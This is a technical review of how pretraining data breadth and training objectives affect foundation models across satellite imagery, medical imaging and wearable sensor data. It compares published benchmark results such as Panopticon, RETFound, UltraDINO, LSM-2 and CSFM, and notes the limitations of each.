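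| Model | Sentinel-1 radar | Sentinel-2 | High-resolution colour | Sentinel-2, same sites as the colour images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best satellite model, same dataset | 76.38 | 78.71 | 73.53 | 75.87 |
| Best satellite model, other datasets | 58.42 | 60.38 | 57.84 | 59.73 |
| Masked autoencoder, photographs | 60.81 | 72.04 | 58.73 | 61.77 |
| DINOv3, photographs | 62.52 | 67.44 | 78.62 | 71.35 |
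| DINOv3, satellite | 62.01 | 68.05 | 50.33 | 66.82 |

Satellite pretraining did better than pretraining on photographs in three of the four columns when the dataset matched, but worse in all four when it didn't. In the last column, one of the "other datasets" was the high-resolution colour images of the same sites, so pretraining on the same places did not make up for the change of sensor.

These comparisons are not fully controlled. The satellite models use different methods, and Park and colleagues don't explain how models built for three colours processed radar or ten-band images. The low score of DINOv3's satellite version on colour images (50.33) may also be partly due to its weak summary token.

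### Where satellite data help most

Satellite models do best on inputs that don't resemble photographs. In GeoCrossBench, frozen Panopticon and the two versions of χViT have the three highest scores on unseen bands. Both models learned from random subsets of bands and from several sensors' images of the same places, and Tamazyan and colleagues think this taught them patterns that the bands share. The lead is small, since frozen DINOv2 came fourth with 21.66, about a point behind Panopticon.

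Waldmann and colleagues found much larger gains when they tested Panopticon on satellites that were not in its pretraining data. They trained only a simple output layer for each task, which could learn from the new sensor. For DINOv2, they also retrained the input layer to accept the new bands. They simulated some of the sensors by combining a very detailed instrument's narrow bands into the target satellite's wider ones.

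| Task and sensor | Measure | Panopticon | DOFA | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land cover, simulated SuperDove | Precision (higher is better) | 85.8 | 63.9 | 66.8 |
| Land cover, simulated MODIS | Precision (higher is better) | 86.2 | 65.8 | 63.6 |
| Soil properties, simulated SuperDove | Error (lower is better) | 0.313 | 0.334 | 1.043 |
| Soil properties, simulated MODIS | Error (lower is better) | 0.321 | 0.338 | 0.639 |
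| Cyclone wind speed, GOES-16 | Error (lower is better) | 0.315 | 0.385 | 0.635 |
| Typhoon wind speed, Himawari | Error (lower is better) | 0.963 | 1.032 | 0.502 |

Panopticon's lead of about 20 points on land cover is the most impressive result here, but the land-cover images come from the EnMAP satellite and from the same project that supplied some of Panopticon's pretraining images, so only the simulated bands were new. The soil images come from an instrument absent from Panopticon's pretraining data, and its error on them was only 5% to 6% lower than DOFA's. Both models did far better than DINOv2 on this task. On typhoons, DINOv2 had about half of Panopticon's error, although both storm tasks use thermal images that look nothing like photographs.

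Waldmann and colleagues also tested which parts of the training mattered. The average score was 86.8 when the matching views were different images of the same place and 82.2 when both came from one image. This supports the idea that matching pairs from different devices, which the microscopy model MorphEm lacked, help an encoder ignore the device.

Adding more sensors did not by itself improve the results. In the first stage of training, a single collection of high-resolution and Sentinel-2 images gave an average score of 83.5. Using four collections from the start gave 73.9, and the scores for radar and simulated sensors fell too. The team therefore began with the single collection and added the others in a second stage. Evidently, the order in which varied data is introduced can determine whether it improves or worsens the results.

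Clay offers a wider survey. Sánchez-Andrade Nuño and colleagues, who include Clay's developers, compared it with other models on 43 benchmarks, taking many of the scores from an independent leaderboard of about 150 models. A few examples show where each kind of pretraining does well:

| Dataset | Input | Clay | Best other satellite model | Best general model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RESISC45 scenes | Aerial colour | 88.1 | 95.2 | 95.8 |
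| AID scenes | Aerial colour | 92.8 | 98.0 | 98.2 |
| BigEarthNet land cover | Sentinel-2 | 73.1 | 78.4 | 70.9 |
| So2Sat urban land types | Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 | 73.0 | 74.8 | 67.2 |
| Canadian crop types | Sentinel-2 for Clay, a full year for the best model | 45 | 66 | 22 |

General models do slightly better on colour images, and satellite models do clearly better when radar or many bands are available. The gap is largest in the crop result. Wheat and barley can look alike on any one day but ripen at different times, so a model that combines a year of images has information that a single image lacks.

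Some of these gaps come from the inputs rather than the pretraining. In many of the tests outside the leaderboard, DINOv2 received three bands while its competitors received ten or more. On data from a 21-band Sentinel-3 sensor that was new to Clay, Clay explained 54% of the variation in plant biomass, while DINOv2 explained 45% using three of the bands. When the GeoCrossBench team fine-tuned DINOv2 on all ten Sentinel-2 bands, it came within 1.5 points of DOFA. Extra bands don't always help. On four of the leaderboard's eleven Sentinel and Landsat classification datasets, Clay scored best with only the three colour bands.

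Clay also transfers poorly between sensors. When its developers trained a land-cover classifier on Sentinel-2 representations and applied it to aerial, Landsat or radar images of the same sites, the classifier's score fell by 41 to 57 points. Clay uses one encoder for every sensor, but the encoder had not learned a representation shared across them, which is consistent with the GeoCrossBench results on unseen bands.

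Copernicus-FM can handle tasks that a model trained on photographs can't without a new input layer, such as predicting ozone from atmospheric measurements. Its ozone error was 789, compared with 1,756 for DOFA and about 1,770 for models trained from scratch. But Copernicus-FM also receives the location and date of each image. Adding these and the size of the area to a smaller version of the model cut the ozone error from 1,598 to 839, and Wang and colleagues found that location mattered most. The variety of sensors may therefore explain only a small part of the improvement. The frozen model beat training from scratch on 11 of the 15 tasks in Wang and colleagues' benchmark.

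### Whether the sensors must show the same place

Panopticon needs images of one place from several sensors, and such pairs can be hard to collect. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Relaxing Cross-Modal Correspondence for Multimodal Remote Sensing Pretraining*, tested whether the pairs have to be exact. They pretrained a network to classify scenes from a colour image and a depth map together, in three ways:

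- exact pairing, where the depth map belongs to the colour image;
- same-class pairing, where it belongs to a different image of the same class, such as another harbour;
- mixed pairing, which uses each kind half of the time.

Their mathematical model describes what the two inputs have in common as

Σ(ρ) = S + ρU

where Σ is the statistical relationship between the two modalities and ρ is the share of exact pairs. S is what all images of a class share, such as the water and piers of harbours. U is what only an exact pair shares, such as the position of one particular ship. Exact pairing (ρ = 1) teaches the network both, and same-class pairing (ρ = 0) teaches it only S. If a later task has no use for the position of the ship, losing U should cost little.

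The team then transferred the encoders to segmenting aerial images of Potsdam, Germany, using colour and measured elevation. The network scored 63.74 when trained from scratch.

| Pretraining | Frozen encoder | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 75.07 | 80.37 |
| Exact pairs | 76.93 | 80.57 |
| Mixed pairs | 77.22 | 80.68 |
| Same-class pairs | 77.06 | 80.64 |

Exact pairs gave the best accuracy of the three pairings on the pretraining data but had no advantage on the new task. The differences between pairings are too small to rank them, since Ma and colleagues ran each experiment twice and reported the run that did better on validation data.

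Adding the second modality gained about 2 points with a frozen encoder and almost nothing after fine-tuning. Pretraining made a much larger difference. After fine-tuning, even the colour-only version scored nearly 17 points higher than the network trained from scratch.

However, the second modality in pretraining consisted of depth maps that another network had estimated from the colour images, so they contained no new measurement of the scene. A radar image would add one, and might give multimodal pretraining a larger advantage. The method also relies on class labels to find its substitute pairs, whereas Panopticon learns without labels and matches images only by their shared location.

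## Medical imaging: specialist models against general image models

A developer of medical imaging software can pretrain on one type of scan, mix several types, or start from a model trained on photographs, such as DINOv2 or DINOv3.

Some medical images are similar to ordinary photographs, such as fundus photographs, which are colour pictures of the back of the eye. Optical coherence tomography (OCT) images are less similar because they show a cross-section through the layers of the retina. PET scans are less similar still because they record where a radioactive tracer collects in the body.

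### Diagnosing disease from eye images

*When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?* (Isztl, Spitznagel and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 or 13 combinations of network and starting weights on each of four tasks. The specialist was RETFound, a family of models with 303 million parameters, pretrained on retinal images. Its strongest competitors were networks with about 28 million parameters, pretrained on ImageNet. The last column gives the average advantage of pretrained models over models trained from scratch, in percentage points.

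| Task | Labelled images | Best compact model | Best RETFound model | Gain from pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight classes of OCT scan | 24,000 | 97.96 | 97.29 | 5.2 |
| Diabetic macular edema (swelling) | 2,264 | 99.24 | 99.06 | 10.7 |
| Glaucoma | 114,381 | 93.19 | 92.57 | 9.1 |
| Five grades of diabetic retinopathy | 143,669 | 69.61 | 71.15 | 18.4 |

Isztl and colleagues fine-tuned every layer of every model with the same labelled images, image preparation, batch size and number of passes through the data, but tuned the learning rate for each architecture. The models still differed in size, architecture and pretraining method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of retinal pretraining data.

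They conclude that RETFound was worth the resources it requires only for grading retinopathy, where the differences between grades are subtle and some grades are rare. Even for retinopathy, the evidence is thin. RETFound was 1.5 points more accurate, but its F1 score, which here gives every grade equal weight, was slightly lower (69.98 against 70.20). On glaucoma, RETFound was less accurate but had the higher F1 score. Each accuracy is the best that a single training run reached on the validation images, with no separate test set. The gap on macular edema amounts to four images at most.

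The RETFound model that did best on retinopathy is only partly a specialist. RETFound-DINOv2 started from the weights of DINOv2, a general image model, and then learned from 904,000 retinal images, according to *Generalist versus Specialist Vision Foundation Models for Ocular Disease and Oculomics* (Zhou, Nderitu and colleagues, 2025). The study compared it with general models on ten tasks, using AUROC. This is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

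After fine-tuning, RETFound-DINOv2 averaged 0.830 and the best DINOv3 model 0.816. This lead of 0.014 is a safer estimate of the benefit from the retinal images than the lead of 0.099 over the DINOv2 model of the same size, which averaged 0.731, because the shared fine-tuning recipe evidently didn't suit every network. The largest DINOv3 model in the study scored 0.605, while the smallest scored 0.801.

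The specialist's lead was larger when the devices and patients changed. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the models to predict heart attacks, strokes and other diseases from retinal images in one patient collection, then tested them on UK Biobank, which used different cameras. RETFound-DINOv2 scored 0.599 and DINOv3 scored 0.549, neither far above chance. RETFound may have benefited because its pretraining images came from the same collection as the fine-tuning labels.

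### From colour photographs to angiograms

In angiography, a doctor injects dye into the patient's blood and a camera records its glow in the vessels of the eye. Angiograms are much scarcer than fundus photographs, so it would help if a model could learn from fundus photographs and work on angiograms. In *When Specialization Helps (and Hurts)*, Pulvirenti, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues (2026) tested this by fine-tuning six models on three angiography tasks, comparing models pretrained on fundus photographs with models pretrained on ordinary photographs.

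The effect of retinal pretraining depended on the objective. Pretraining with DINOv2's method or with token reconstruction, in which the encoder recovers tokens instead of pixels, consistently improved the angiography results. Pretraining with masked reconstruction made the models transfer less well. According to the first author's thesis, *Evaluating Cross-Domain Adaptation Strategies for Foundation Models* (Pulvirenti, 2025), RETFound's masked version was pretrained on nearly a million retinal images, and RETFound Green, the token-reconstruction model, on only 75,000.

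*When Specialization Helps (and Hurts)* attributes the failure to "attention collapse." A transformer layer has several attention heads, which can each focus on different parts of an image. In the masked models, the attention patterns had become nearly uniform, so the features distinguished less between regions. The other retinal models kept varied patterns that focused on particular regions.

The training objectives may explain the difference in transfer. Fundus photographs look alike, with dark vessels on an orange background, so a model trained to fill in hidden pixels can predict many of them by learning this typical appearance. This helps little with angiograms, where the vessels are bright against a dark background. Self-distillation instead rewards features that stay the same when the crop or colours change, such as the shape of a vessel, and these transfer better. The attention measurements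 are consistent with this explanation, but they don't prove that collapse caused the poor transfer.

The two large RETFound models give a closer comparison because they have the same architecture and were pretrained on the same 904,000 images. On Zhou and colleagues' ten tasks, the DINOv2 version averaged 0.830 and the masked version 0.809. However, the models differed in their starting weights as well as their training objectives. *Representation Transfer of Foundation Models for Ultra-Widefield Retinal Imaging* (Gong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) kept the architecture and pretraining data (ImageNet) the same and varied the objective. When tested on retinal images with frozen encoders, masked reconstruction did worse than self-distillation and supervised training. Fine-tuning part of the encoder removed much of the gap, so the masked model was a better starting point than its frozen-encoder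 results suggested.

Masked reconstruction can work well across modalities if the data include matching pairs. *EyeMVP* (2026) used it on fundus photographs and OCT scans of the same eyes, so the encoder had to learn how the surface of the retina relates to its deeper structure. After pretraining, the model needs only the photograph. It matched or beat other retinal models overall on 15 tasks, with consistent gains where the structure of the macula or optic nerve mattered. Pretraining on images of the same organ is not enough if they come from a different modality. The part of *OphMAE* (2026) trained on greyscale OCT images trailed RETFound by 1.3 to 16.1 AUROC points on colour fundus photographs.

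### From CT to MRI

CT scanners measure how strongly tissue absorbs X-rays, while MRI scanners use magnetic fields and radio waves. Both show anatomy in three dimensions, but the same organ can be bright in one and dark in the other. Jiang and Veeraraghavan (2026), in *Benchmarking transferability of SSL pretraining to same and different modality segmentation tasks*, pretrained the same network on the same 10,412 CT scans with nine different objectives. The scans covered the body from head to pelvis and came from several institutions and scanner manufacturers.

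The objectives fall into four groups:

- reconstruction, from masked, partly erased or intact scans;
- self-distillation, with DINO or iBOT;
- contrastive learning or predicting how far a scan has been rotated;
- combinations, including SMIT, which Jiang and Veeraraghavan had developed earlier.

SMIT reconstructs masked patches and trains a student network to match a teacher's output for those patches and for the whole scan.

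Jiang and Veeraraghavan then fine-tuned the models to outline abdominal organs and lung tumours in CT and MRI, and liver and kidney tumours in CT. They measured the Dice score:

Dice = 2 × overlap / (predicted volume + true volume)

If a tumour fills 100 units of volume and a model marks 80, of which 72 are correct, the score is 144/180 = 0.8.

SMIT was the most accurate throughout, scoring 0.80 on organs in CT and 0.79 in MRI. SimMIM, a simpler form of masked reconstruction, usually came second. Outlining an organ depends on local detail, which masked reconstruction trains a model to predict. The retinal studies mostly tested diagnosis from the whole image, which may explain why these results seem to contradict the angiography study.

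Pretraining on CT scans also improved results on MRI. On lung tumours, it raised the score from about 0.63 to 0.79 in MRI and from 0.61 to 0.73 in CT. The MRI test had only 17 scans, so the larger gain there may not be reliable. The study also has no model pretrained on MRI for comparison, so it doesn't measure how much performance is lost by changing modality.

The choice of pretraining objective mattered most when Jiang and Veeraraghavan fine-tuned on only 5 or 10 labelled scans. With so few scans, every model did worse on organs in MRI than on organs in CT. With 100 labelled CT scans, a network with no pretraining scored 0.82 on organs and SMIT scored 0.87. Even with 350 labelled scans, the network with no pretraining scored 0.66 on lung tumours, compared with 0.73 for SMIT.

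Jiang and Veeraraghavan compared each layer's output before and after fine-tuning to find out which layers the models reused. Their measure, centered kernel alignment, is high when a layer still treats the same pairs of inputs as similar. On CT tasks, SMIT's early and middle layers changed little and its last layers changed a lot, while on MRI tasks every model changed at every layer. With more MRI labels, SMIT's early and middle layers changed less, perhaps because the extra examples showed which CT features were still useful.

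When fine-tuned on five MRI scans of lung tumours, the contrastive model reused features in all its layers but was among the least accurate, so reusing features doesn't necessarily make a model accurate.

### Two million ultrasound images from one country

The strongest case for narrow data comes from fetal ultrasound. In *General Methods Make Great Domain-specific Foundation Models*, Ambsdorf, Munk and colleagues (2025) pretrained UltraDINO from scratch on 2 million images from the Danish screening programme. They used DINOv2's training method without tuning it for ultrasound. All the images came from machines made by one manufacturer, GE.

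They tested it on images from China (outlining the baby's head and the mother's pubic joint), Brazil (outlining organs in the baby's abdomen) and Spain (naming the standard view). The first three columns below are Dice scores and the last two are F1 scores, all out of 100.

| Pretraining images | China, 4 patients | Brazil, 20 images | Brazil, 942 images | Spain, fine-tuned | Spain, linear probe |
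|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million fetal ultrasound (UltraDINO) | 86.01 | 74.24 | 79.51 | 94.54 | 95.06 |
| 2 million ultrasound, many organs (USFM) | 83.05 | 66.48 | 78.86 | 93.94 | 42.78 |
| 142 million photographs (DINOv2) | 83.55 | 69.11 | 79.26 | 94.00 | 76.61 |
| 1.3 million photographs (iBOT) | 83.84 | 71.94 | 78.91 | 94.02 | 85.24 |
| None | 79.92 | 63.28 | 78.53 | 84.79 | – |

UltraDINO led in every column, and by almost 10 points in the linear probe. iBOT is the fairest comparison, since its method is closely related to DINOv2's and it used a similar number of images to UltraDINO. More photographs did not help DINOv2, which had about 70 times as many images as UltraDINO but did worse than iBOT in four of the five columns, and by nearly 9 points in the linear probe.

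With plenty of labels, the advantage almost disappeared. On the full Brazilian set, UltraDINO led DINOv2 by a quarter of a point. UltraDINO worked in other countries despite its narrow source, but every test used ultrasound from pregnancy, so the results don't show how it would do on other scans, such as those of an adult heart.

USFM's low scores may have causes other than mixing organs. It also learned by masked reconstruction, and Ambsdorf and colleagues couldn't retrain it on their images because its pretraining code wasn't public. The ranking of models also depends on how they are tested. Dvornek (2026), in *Benchmarking Ultrasound Foundation Models for Fetal Plane Classification*, also trained classifiers on Spanish fetal images. USFM was the best ultrasound model when fully fine-tuned, with an F1 score of 94.8 in Spain and 95.2 on an African test set, but FetalCLIP was best with frozen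 encoders. Two other ultrasound models, MOFO and UltraSAM, sometimes did worse than models pretrained on photographs, so pretraining on the right modality doesn't guarantee a better model.

### How far photographs can take a model

DINOv3 was trained on 1.7 billion photographs, twelve times as many as DINOv2. *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests the model, with its weights frozen, on many kinds of medical image. The first four rows of the table give AUROC and the last gives Dice, both out of 100.

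| Task | Best DINOv3 model | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| 14 findings in chest X-rays | 78.7 | 77.7 (BiomedCLIP) |
| Pneumonia in chest X-rays | 87.1 | 88.3 (BiomedCLIP) |
| 18 findings in chest CT | 79.8 | 73.1 (CT-CLIP) |
| Breast cancer in lymph-node slides | 84.0 | 96.5 (UNI) |
| Tumours in whole-body PET/CT | 14.5 | 62.5 (VSmTrans) |

On X-rays and CT, DINOv3 was about as good as the medical models or better, although one of them, CT-CLIP, was trained on only about 50,000 scans. On pathology slides, it was far behind UNI, a specialist pathology model, and did no better than an older network pretrained on ImageNet. Slides have the same three colour channels as photographs, so sharing those channels isn't enough for good transfer. Liu, Chen and colleagues suggest that DINOv3 mainly learned the shapes of objects, which help with a lung or a heart but less with the fine texture of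 cells.

The PET result exaggerates the effect of pretraining because VSmTrans was trained in full for segmentation, while DINOv3 stayed frozen and processed each scan one slice at a time. *DINOv2 for PET* (De Maeyer, Brackenier and colleagues, 2026) makes a fairer comparison between three frozen encoders of the same size, all trained with DINOv2's method. The first was trained on 142 million photographs, the second on 1.35 million CT, MRI and ultrasound images, and the third on 16,776 PET images from 4,194 scans.

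The PET encoder outlined tumours better than each of the other models in all 30 comparisons. Its AUROC for classifying scans as normal or abnormal was 0.055 higher than the photograph model's when both used a tenth of the labels, but the two tied when they used all the labels. It was also better at predicting when head and neck cancer would return, although its pretraining data included the scans used for that task.

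Under the additive rule, the segmentation result would imply that a photograph contributes less than an eight-thousandth as much as a PET image. This estimate is too low, because the benefit of adding photographs shrinks as they accumulate, but it shows how little quantity can make up for a poor match. The encoder trained on other medical scans did about as well as the photograph model. De Maeyer and colleagues conclude that the important difference is between images of structure and images of function, not between medical and ordinary images. However, the mixed medical set was about a hundred times smaller than the photograph set, so an encoder trained on a larger one might have done better.

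Further pretraining can also improve a photograph model. *MedDINOv3* (2025) continued DINOv3's pretraining on medical images and adapted its architecture. The resulting model beat nnU-Net, a strong segmentation method trained without photographs, by 2.6 and 5.5 points on two abdominal organ datasets, and roughly equalled it on tumours. Another network built on DINOv3 without this extra pretraining did not beat nnU-Net.

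### Small lesions and few labels

Specialist pretraining may help with subtle diagnoses, as the retinopathy result suggests, but it doesn't solve every problem with fine detail. *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (2026) tested five frozen models, including RAD-DINO, which was pretrained on about 880,000 chest X-rays. It attributes the loss of small lesions, in both specialist and general models, to the step that combines all the patches into one summary of the image. For example, if a nodule fills one patch out of 256, a plain average gives it only about 0.4% of the weight.

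A developer can avoid some of this loss without new pretraining. De Maeyer and colleagues gave their classifier every patch token so that a small tumour wouldn't be lost in a summary of the whole image, and Gong and colleagues divided each retinal image into 25 overlapping tiles.

With more labels, a specialist's advantage shrinks in some tests and grows in others. In ultrasound and PET, the advantage was largest with few labels. In the retinal tests of Zhou and colleagues, RETFound-DINOv2 scored higher than DINOv3 with all the training data but slightly lower with a tenth of it (0.720 against 0.728). In the tests of Isztl and colleagues, RETFound won only on the task with the most labelled images. Fundus photographs may be similar enough to ordinary ones that DINOv3 already has most of the features that help when labels are few. For PET scans and ultrasound images, a general model has to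 learn more of these features during fine-tuning, and a few dozen labelled examples may not be enough.

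## Wearable and cardiac sensors: many devices against one

Smartwatches record under less controlled conditions than hospital scanners, which work in a fairly controlled setting. Over months of recording, the strap loosens, the battery runs out and the wearer eventually changes watches. To recognise activities or heart problems from these recordings, developers can pretrain a model on data from many devices and signals, or on a large collection from one kind of sensor.

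### What the sensors record

An accelerometer measures acceleration along three perpendicular axes. Gravity is part of the reading, so a watch lying still on a table reads about 1 g along its vertical axis. Turning the watch on its side moves that reading to another axis. Wearing it on another part of the body also changes the signal. When someone cycles, for example, the ankle moves in steady circles while a wrist on the handlebars hardly moves. Many devices also have a gyroscope, which measures rotation.

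An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. Each lead shows that activity from one direction. A standard hospital ECG has 12 leads, while a watch may have only one.

Photoplethysmography (PPG) is the method behind the green lights on the back of a smartwatch. The sensor shines light into the skin and measures how much comes back, which changes with every heartbeat as blood fills and leaves the vessels. PPG doesn't need firm attachment, but motion, daylight and a loose strap all distort the signal.

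The sampling rate limits which movements a recording can capture. If someone takes exactly two steps per second, a sensor that takes one reading per second records every second step at the same point, so the motion looks constant. In *Inertia-1*, Xu, Anand and colleagues (2026) pretrained separate models on wrist recordings at 20, 5 and 1 readings per second and tested them on HHAR, a set of activity recordings from several types of phone and watch. As the rate dropped, one model's AUROC (out of 100) fell from 90.9 to 84.8 and then 76.3, and another's fell from 96.1 to 90.6 and then 51.3, which is close to guessing. On WEAR, a dataset of outdoor exercise, the first model lost less than a point at the lowest rate, but the second lost 28.

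Differences in gain and offset between devices are easier to remove. In the microscope example, it was impossible to tell from a single reading whether the device had added a constant. In a time series, the lowest and highest values in each window serve as reference points, and software can rescale them to 0 and 1. If a pulse signal runs from 40 to 60, a reading of 45 becomes 0.25. On a device that doubles every value and adds 10, the signal runs from 90 to 130, and the same reading is 100, which also becomes 0.25. But rescaling discards the absolute strength of the pulse, and noise can distort the result. If a jolt sends one reading on the first device to 140, the 45 becomes 0.05.

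### Learning from recordings with gaps

Wearable recordings have gaps because wearers take watches off to charge them, sensors switch off to save power, and software discards implausible readings. In *LSM-2*, Xu, Narayanswamy and colleagues (2025) examined 1.6 million day-long recordings and found that none was complete and that, on average, 49% of the data was missing. Developers often fill the gaps with estimates, so the encoder learns partly from values no sensor measured.

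The driving models in an earlier section dealt with absent sensors by balancing the losses. LSM-2 instead treats a real gap like a patch that masked reconstruction has already hidden:

1. The software divides the day into ten-minute patches for each of 26 signals, such as heart rate and skin temperature. This gives 26 × 144 = 3,744 tokens.
2. It marks every token with missing data. These tokens form the "inherited" mask.
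3. It adds an "artificial" mask in one of three patterns, chosen at random. The first hides 80% of the tokens at random. The second hides every signal for half of the day, as if the watch were off the wrist. The third hides half of the signals for the whole day, as if some sensors were off.
4. It removes a fixed number of masked tokens, equal to half of the total, before the encoder runs. The attention layers ignore any masked tokens that remain.
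5. A decoder fills in the masked patches. The loss counts only the artificially hidden ones, because only they have known values.

For example, suppose a recording has ten tokens, four of them missing. The artificial mask covers five tokens, including two of the missing ones, so seven are masked in total. The software removes five of these seven, which leaves three visible tokens and two masked ones that the encoder ignores. The loss counts only the three masked tokens that had real values. Removing the same number of tokens from every recording lets the software process recordings in batches, and halving the sequence cuts attention comparisons to a quarter.

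With every sensor available, LSM-2 was barely better at recognising 20 activities than its predecessor, LSM-1, which filled gaps in the data with estimates (F1 scores of 0.474 and 0.470). Without the accelerometer, LSM-2 fell to 0.20 and LSM-1 to 0.14. Without PPG, LSM-2's score for detecting high blood pressure fell from 0.65 to 0.61 and LSM-1's from 0.64 to 0.57. LSM-2's frozen representation was much worse at recognising activities than a conventional network that Xu, Narayanswamy and colleagues trained directly on about 100,000 labelled activities, which scored 0.729.

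Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data*, used the same masking method for SensorFM on a much larger scale. They sampled ten weeks of data from each of five million people in more than 100 countries, using five sensors (PPG, accelerometer, altimeter, thermometer and skin conductance). They report the total as over two billion hours and over a trillion minutes. Two billion hours is only 120 billion minutes, so the trillion figure apparently counts the same minute separately for several signals.

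SensorFM's inputs are 34 features that summarise each minute, such as average heart rate and number of steps, rather than raw waveforms. These summaries make it practical to model whole days and may also hide some differences between devices, but they lose the shape of individual heartbeats.

Linear classifiers and regressions on SensorFM's frozen representation beat a conventional set of hand-designed daily statistics on 34 of 35 health-related tasks. They also beat predictions from age, sex, body-mass index and race alone on 24 of 30. The largest model, pretrained on all five million people, did better on nearly every task than a much smaller model pretrained on 5,000 people.

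None of this tests whether five sensors are better than one, because the scaling experiments vary the number of people and the model size but not the sensors. The watches are all Fitbit or Pixel models, and Narayanswamy and colleagues warn that transfer to other makers' devices "is not guaranteed."

### How a model learns to cope without a sensor

*HeteroWear* (Mohammadpour and Shaeri, 2026) is much smaller. It combined eight public datasets with recordings from 173 people, who wore various devices on the wrist, chest, ankle and elsewhere. Its encoder processes each sensor separately, adds learned codes for signal type, body location, device and sampling rate, and then uses attention to combine whichever sensors are present.

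Pretraining combines masked reconstruction, sensor dropout and contrastive learning. Masked reconstruction predicts only the average and spread of each hidden patch. Sensor dropout randomly removes entire signal types, body locations or single channels. Contrastive learning then treats two incomplete versions of the same moment as a matching pair. If one contains only the phone's accelerometer and the other only the watch's, the encoder has to extract what the two signals have in common.

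Mohammadpour and Shaeri tested these parts on HHAR, which they left out of pretraining. They measured performance with macro-F1, which combines false alarms and misses for each activity and weights all activities equally.

| Pretraining on the other seven datasets | All sensors | Half of the channels removed | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.741 | 0.563 | 76.0% |
| Masked reconstruction | 0.758 | 0.560 | 73.9% |
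| With contrastive learning | 0.787 | 0.606 | 77.0% |
| With sensor dropout | 0.801 | 0.650 | 81.1% |
| With both | 0.823 | 0.691 | 84.0% |

Every pretrained model in the table learned from the same varied data. Masked reconstruction gained only 0.017 from this data and did not make the model more robust to missing channels, while the full method gained 0.082. As with the satellite model Panopticon, varied data was much more useful when the training objective made the encoder match different sensors' views of the same thing. But the model without pretraining never trained with sensor dropout, so some of the difference in robustness may come from dropout. Training a model from scratch with dropout would show how much dropout contributes.

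The codes for device and location also helped. Without them, the full method's score fell from 0.823 to 0.781.

### Testing on other devices

Missing sensors are one problem, but a replacement watch with all the same sensors may also record differently. Mohammadpour and Shaeri studied this by fine-tuning on some devices and testing on others. In WISDM, another activity dataset, people carried a phone and wore a watch.

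| Test | No pretraining | HeteroWear | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| WISDM, phone to watch | 0.491 | 0.556 | 0.065 |
| WISDM, watch to phone | 0.538 | 0.591 | 0.053 |
| HHAR, first held-out device | 0.676 | 0.755 | 0.079 |
| HHAR, second held-out device | 0.703 | 0.771 | 0.068 |

HeteroWear scored higher every time, but on HHAR the gain was no larger than the 0.082 on familiar devices. Pretraining improved activity recognition on HHAR but didn't reduce the drop in score when the device changed. On WISDM, the gain on familiar devices was only 0.028, so pretraining seems to have reduced the effect of device shift on that dataset. This comparison is rough, because the tests on familiar devices used different training data and, for WISDM, both devices at once.

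These results are also limited evidence about breadth. HeteroWear beat the same network without pretraining, but Mohammadpour and Shaeri didn't pretrain that network on a similar amount of data from one device. They also didn't vary the amount of data, so they can't separate the effect of variety from the effect of size. The other datasets include phones and watches similar to the held-out devices, so the results don't show transfer to completely new device types. Each result comes from a single run, and HHAR has only nine people.

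Another of their experiments shows that pretraining on varied data can hurt performance. They pretrained a simpler network on one accelerometer channel from each of five datasets, using only masked reconstruction. On four of the five datasets, the fine-tuned network did worse than the same network without pretraining. On HARTH, which has recordings from the chest and thigh, pretraining lowered the score from 0.547 to 0.253. The score improved only on HHAR, from 0.563 to 0.634.

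### Clinical recordings and daily life

Variation can also come from one kind of sensor in uncontrolled conditions. In *Pulse-PPG*, Saha, Xu and colleagues (2025) pretrained a model on PPG recordings from 120 people going about their lives during a 100-day study. They kept the noise, reasoning that it contains information about movement and surroundings.

Noise makes it hard to find individual heartbeats, so their method compares short shapes instead. Take two recordings, A and B. For each short piece of A, a network searches B for similar pieces and combines them into a reconstruction. The distance between the recordings is then

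d(A, B) = Σ (reconstructed piece − piece of A)²

where the sum runs over the pieces of A. If B contains similar pulse shapes, the reconstruction is good and the distance is small. A contrastive method then trains the encoder to give recordings with small distances similar representations.

Pulse-PPG, pretrained on field data, beat PaPaGei, an open model pretrained on clean clinical PPG, on 10 of 11 tasks. The amounts of data were similar, with 822,247 four-minute segments (about 55,000 hours) for Pulse-PPG and about 57,000 hours for PaPaGei, according to *Benchmarking Generalist and Specialist Time-Series Foundation Models for PPG-Based Health Assessment* (Kataria, Wu and colleagues, 2025). Because the two models also use different training methods, Saha and colleagues tested two methods, pretraining with each on field and clinical data separately. With both methods, field data gave better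 results on laboratory recordings from wearables.

This is good evidence for pretraining on noisy field data if the model will run on a watch. It is weaker evidence for breadth in general, because field recordings resemble laboratory recordings from wearables more than hospital recordings do. The field data also came from only one study and one kind of signal. Their variety came from movement, light and strap fit, which also affect the signal a watch records.

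The cardiac model CSFM is much broader. Gu, Tang and colleagues pretrained it on ECG, PPG and written reports from about 1.7 million people in the United States and Brazil (*Cardiac health assessment across scenarios and devices using a multimodal foundation model*, 2026). It learns by masked reconstruction of both stretches of time and whole channels, so it can accept 12-lead ECG, single-lead ECG or PPG.

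Gu and colleagues compared CSFM with networks trained from scratch on each task. The table gives the best result from each group.

| Task | Signal | Measure | CSFM | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, CinC17 dataset | Wearable ECG | Macro-F1 | 0.677 | 0.634 |
| Diagnosis, PTB-XL dataset | 12-lead ECG | Macro-F1 | 0.357 | 0.328 |
| Diagnosis, SimBand dataset | Wearable PPG | Macro-F1 | 0.398 | 0.357 |
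| Death within one year | 6-lead ECG | AUROC | 0.844 | 0.816 |
| False alarms in intensive care | ECG and PPG | AUROC | 0.967 | 0.931 |

CSFM is ahead in every row, but not always by a clear margin. On CinC17, its 95% confidence interval (0.656 to 0.699) lies inside the other group's (0.558 to 0.710). On SimBand, its interval is wide, from 0.279 to 0.516.

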